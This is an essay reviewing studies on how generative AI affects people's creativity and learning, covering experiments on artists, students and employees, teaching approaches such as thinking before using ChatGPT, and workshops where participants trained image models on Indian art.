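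Most artists sensibly stopped earlier when they had access to AI. It cut the average working time by 24 minutes, and many people finished after about an hour. They seem to have followed the same rule with and without AI, stopping once they had achieved little in the previous 15 minutes.

Chen, Gong and colleagues call this pattern a "mathematical inevitability" if excellent work takes as long with AI as without it. Suppose an excellent picture scores 80 points and takes 150 minutes either way. Without AI, the artist has 53 points after an hour and gains the last 27 in 90 minutes, or 3 points every ten minutes. With AI, she has 53 points after 15 minutes and needs another 135 minutes to gain the same 27, or 2 points every ten minutes. The premise could be false, since a better tool might also speed up the finishing touches.

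The paper's results on quality are less gloomy than its title suggests. The average quality of the artists' pictures rose slightly with AI, though the increase could be due to chance. With AI, 77% of the artists worked for less time than before and 36% produced a worse picture, but if AI made no difference, about half would do worse the second time by chance.

The experiment didn't test what anyone learned, but it suggests how AI could get in the way of learning. The artists who used AI skipped hours of work in which a student would figure out things like why a hand looks wrong. Among these artists, spending more time on a picture was no longer associated with a better result. Those who had drawn the best first pictures also lost most of their advantage. The correlation between scores on the two pictures was 0.13 among AI users, compared with 0.43 in the group without AI. This helps weaker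 artists who have a deadline, but it gives beginners less reason to practise.

AI can also encourage people to try more options. *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026) quotes an architecture student who would normally stop after two or three room layouts but tried five or six with AI. People may explore more and polish less, so whether this helps them learn depends on which skill they needed to practise.

### After the AI has gone

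The best-known evidence of lasting harm comes from *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). Each day for a week, 61 students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object and also proposed new features for a product. On days 2 to 6, 31 of them had ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days 1, 7 and 30. The researchers then used a language model to measure how similar the students' answers were in meaning.

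| Similarity of the uses students listed | Day 1 | Days 2–6 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked alone throughout** | 0.36 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Had ChatGPT on days 2–6** | 0.35 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

ChatGPT improved the ratings of students' ideas while they had it. Most of that advantage disappeared on day 7, but some of the similarity among their ideas remained. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run".

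A difference of 0.06 on one task about a sponge isn't strong evidence that five days with a chatbot changes how someone thinks a month later. The gap between the groups doubled from day 7 to day 30, although a lasting effect of the experiment should have faded. On another measure, how much the ideas varied in meaning, the groups scored the same on day 7 but very differently on day 30. Some students may have kept using ChatGPT for other things during those three weeks. The experiment is worth repeating with more people and more objects.

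Other experiments disagree about whether using AI harms people's own abilities. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports two randomised experiments in which AI improved people's work while they had it but may have hindered them afterwards. By contrast, *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2024) found that experts judged designers' work more creative when they used AI, and that AI had no significant effect on the designers' own creative ability. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that debate has neglected the slow loss of abilities people stop using. Their argument is theoretical, and experiments lasting an hour or a week provide little evidence about the effects of using AI for ten years.

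Another objection is that the unaided test is unfair, and I think this is right about some skills. People will usually have AI to hand, and nobody asks photographers to prove they can paint. A songwriter who can no longer think of rhymes by herself has lost little if a program supplies them. But she needs to know what she wants to say whether or not she uses the program.

### Watching your own thinking

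Metacognition means watching and steering your own thinking, for example by setting a goal or noticing that a plan isn't working. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) proposes that regular use of AI strengthens some metacognitive abilities and neglects others. The table applies the paper's six abilities to the song about the grandmother.

| Ability | In the song | Expected effect of regular AI use |
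|---|---|---|
| **Intent formation** | Deciding that the song is about her temper, not her death | Often bypassed |
| **Exploratory planning** | Considering a waltz, a quarrel or a list of her sayings | Reduced |
| **Partner modelling** | Learning which requests the generator handles well | Strengthened |
| **Surface control** | Regenerating the second verse until it fits the tune | Strengthened |
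| **Originality evaluation** | Asking whether anyone else would have got this chorus | Neglected |
| **Reflective integration** | Working out afterwards why the third version was better | Often skipped |

Users practise the two strengthened abilities constantly, because every new request brings an immediate result, but nothing in the usual chat window prompts them to practise the other four. This would explain why people feel more creative with AI while their work grows more alike, since they are improving at some abilities but not at those that would make their work distinctive. Mikeda recommends that teachers develop students' habits of reflection and ability to judge originality before they start using AI routinely.

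Mikeda offers this as a framework for others to test. One field experiment fits it fairly well. In *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to a random selection of 250 employees at a technology consulting firm for a week. Supervisors and outside reviewers rated the results. According to Tulane University, ChatGPT made employees more creative only if they thought critically about their own work. But Rice Business reports that the researchers measured this with a survey at the end of the week, which asked employees how well they had planned and monitored what they did. Reflective employees may also have been more able or more experienced, so the experiment doesn't show that teaching others to reflect would help them as much.

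People also find it hard to judge by introspection how original their work is, as the lookalike student homepages showed. Mikeda suggests that software could show users how their work compares with typical AI output. A teacher can offer a similar comparison by hanging thirty pictures on one wall.

There is evidence that people do more original work when they have a better view of it. In *Artificial intelligence enhances human creativity through real-time evaluative feedback*, De Chantal, Beaty and colleagues (2025) had AI assess people's ideas and sketches rather than supply its own. Originality improved among 554 people online and 36,198 visitors to a museum exhibit, partly because the feedback changed how original they thought their work was. The feedback was immediate, so the result doesn't show that people became better at judging their work without it.

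### Spotting a bad idea and having a better one

Many courses aim to teach students to evaluate what AI produces. *Evaluating AI's Ideas* (DiStefano, Zeitlen and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. The researchers asked 99 engineering students and 212 psychology students to solve an engineering design problem, rate ideas that GPT-3.5 had generated beforehand, and then revise their own solution. The engineering students' solutions were more original and effective, but both groups improved by similar amounts. Psychology students tended to adopt existing ideas, while engineering students came up with more new ones.

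Expertise and creative ability at the start predicted how good the revised design was, but Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues point out in their review that accuracy in judging the AI's ideas did not. A student can recognise a poor idea and still have nothing better to offer. They add that the study measured revision, not selection, so good judgement may still matter to someone choosing which of fifty generated pictures to show.

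DiStefano told WPSU (2025) that people with more creativity and expertise "did best". That is true of their final designs, but they didn't gain more from the AI than the others. Part of everyone's improvement may have come from having a second try.

What students need to know probably depends on which part of the work AI does. *Generative AI Does Not Erase Individual Differences in Human Creativity* reports that people who wrote more original stories alone also wrote better ones with GPT-4o, but that drawing skill gave illustrators much less of an advantage once they had an image generator. This may be because an image generator does the drawing, while a story still depends heavily on what the writer asks for and keeps. If so, an art school could more safely cut hours from rendering than from composition and subject.

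### Craft first

Teachers who want students to learn craft before using AI can cite *A New Muse* (Bushnell and Harrison, 2025), a study of a fiction course at Oregon State University. Bushnell and Harrison spent most of the ten-week term teaching description, character and point of view. Then 31 students each wrote three scenes about an unusual day at work. They wrote the first without AI, the second with ChatGPT but no guidance, and the third with ChatGPT after watching three short video lessons. The videos taught students to use ChatGPT to brainstorm and find bland passages, but to make the choices and write the scenes themselves. Two experienced writing teachers scored each scene's creativity from 1 to 7 without knowing how it had been written.

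| | No AI | ChatGPT, no guidance | ChatGPT after lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 31 students** | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| **15 lowest scorers without AI** | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| **7 in the middle** | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| **9 highest scorers without AI** | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Using AI without guidance moved everyone's results closer to the average. Luck explains some of this, because a student who had an unusually good day on the first scene would probably do worse on the next. But luck alone wouldn't explain why the best writers fell below the class average and then recovered. For those nine students, less than twenty minutes of teaching seems to have reversed most of the decline.

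The study is weaker evidence for teaching craft first. Every student had the same craft lessons, so the study had no comparison group. Everyone also wrote the scenes in the same order, so the third scene may have benefited from practice. The students never wrote a fourth scene without AI.

In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) had 196 university students improve a product in one of three ways: alone, with ChatGPT however they liked, or by thinking of their own ideas first and then developing them with ChatGPT. All of the students then invented a product without AI. Those who used ChatGPT freely did best on the first task, mostly by telling it to produce the solutions. On the second task, they did no better than those who had worked alone, and the students who had thought first did better than both groups.

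This is the most useful result for teachers, although it comes from product design and a single later task. Free use of ChatGPT didn't leave students worse off than working alone, but it taught them nothing that showed up later. Thinking before using ChatGPT was the better method, but it brought no gain on the first task, so a teacher who graded only that task would have rewarded students who learned less.

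### AI throughout, or a record of the process

Other courses use AI from the beginning. Zhuang and Li (2026), in *The influence of collaborative music creation supported by generative artificial intelligence*, studied 405 university students in China and found that AI support increased their interest in creating music, their confidence and their sense of competence. These are useful to a beginner, but a program that composes a good tune could make someone feel competent whether or not they had learned to compose.

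*Differentiated Empowerment and Boundary Effects of AI-Assisted Music Learning* pools studies of music lessons that use AI and finds an average gain in creativity of 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. But results vary so much that a new study might find anything from a loss of 2.6 standard deviations to a gain of 5.0, by the paper's estimate. The average is therefore of little use in predicting how a particular way of teaching will affect creativity.

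Adding AI to a course may not by itself make students more creative. *Enhancing student creativity in AIGC design education* reports on a comparison group of 40 design students who weren't taught with the method under study. Their average creativity score was 3.39 before the course and 3.38 after. The spread of their scores also narrowed, which the paper describes as growing homogeneity, but two students can get the same score for completely different designs.

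The choice of tool may matter as well as the timing. Wei and Li's *Generative AI configurations across creative phases* (2026), an experiment with 120 art and design students, found that text-based AI helped more than image generators when students were exploring ideas. This may be because a written suggestion still leaves the student to imagine the picture.

A third approach is to have students document how they worked, so that teachers can see decisions that aren't visible in the finished work. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), one group of design students described a checklist for judging whether each AI suggestion was feasible, fitted the brief and matched what interviewees had told them. Others used AI text as a starting point and rewrote it in their own voice. A team in *Tracing the Invisible* (2025) noted that the names AI generated were "uninspired, but sparked inspiration".

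However, they are poor evidence that keeping records makes students better. Students know who will read their records and have good reason to report rejecting the AI's ideas. Keeping a record also won't make students consider originality unless somebody asks them to, since the website students who recorded their thoughts hardly mentioned it. *Psychological associations between perceived generative AI-supported learning and creative design performance*, a study of a 72-hour design course, found that good work was more closely associated with analysis, feedback, revision and presentation than with a belief that AI was helpful. That course had no comparison group either.

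None of these studies compares the three approaches, and a teacher could combine them. For now, the best-supported advice is to have students form their own idea before they open the program, though this applies more to a single task than to a whole course.

### Training the model yourself

Even well-taught students usually have to use a model as it is. The Beyond Bias project, launched in March 2025 by the AI company Gooey.AI and the German cultural institute Goethe-Institut in India, let people change the model. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops with over 200 participants, including workshops in New Delhi, in Pune and at the Royal College of Art in London. Participants collected pictures and used them to train LoRAs, small add-ons that alter a downloadable image model.

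Many participants had noticed that ordinary generators stereotyped Indian art. A request for a Mughal miniature, a small, densely detailed court painting, tended to produce a symmetrical palace full of people in decorative clothes. Participants made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. One woman generated images and video based on her own embroidery.

People have to make more decisions to build a training set than to write a prompt. Someone who types "Mughal miniature" can leave the interpretation to the program. A group choosing pictures to train on has to decide which ones are good examples and what they have in common, so it practises the first of Mikeda's abilities, deciding what you want. The group gains some control over the tool as well as access to it. At the London workshop, participants could decide whether to make their datasets public and let future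 models train on them.

The project also produced a manifesto calling for transparency, fair pay and community stewardship. Representatives of institutions in India, Europe and the United States wrote it over two roundtables, so most workshop participants probably had less say in the manifesto than in the pictures. The manifesto doesn't bind the companies that build large models, and participants complained that they were still adapting commercial models whose training data they couldn't inspect.

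The workshops show that people without much technical expertise can do this work, but not how much they learn from it. Participants ran the tools about 1,600 times, or fewer than eight times each on average. Prasad and colleagues report what people made and said, but did not test their skills before and after the workshops or compare them with anyone else. One of the three authors works for Gooey.AI, which built the tools.

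A fair comparison would need one group that trained a model on miniatures, one that only prompted an ordinary model, and one that spent the same number of hours studying miniatures with a painter. A month later, researchers could ask all three groups to make a new picture in that tradition and explain their choices to someone who knows the tradition well. If the painter's group did best, the benefit of the workshops might come mainly from looking closely at the pictures, which people can do without AI.
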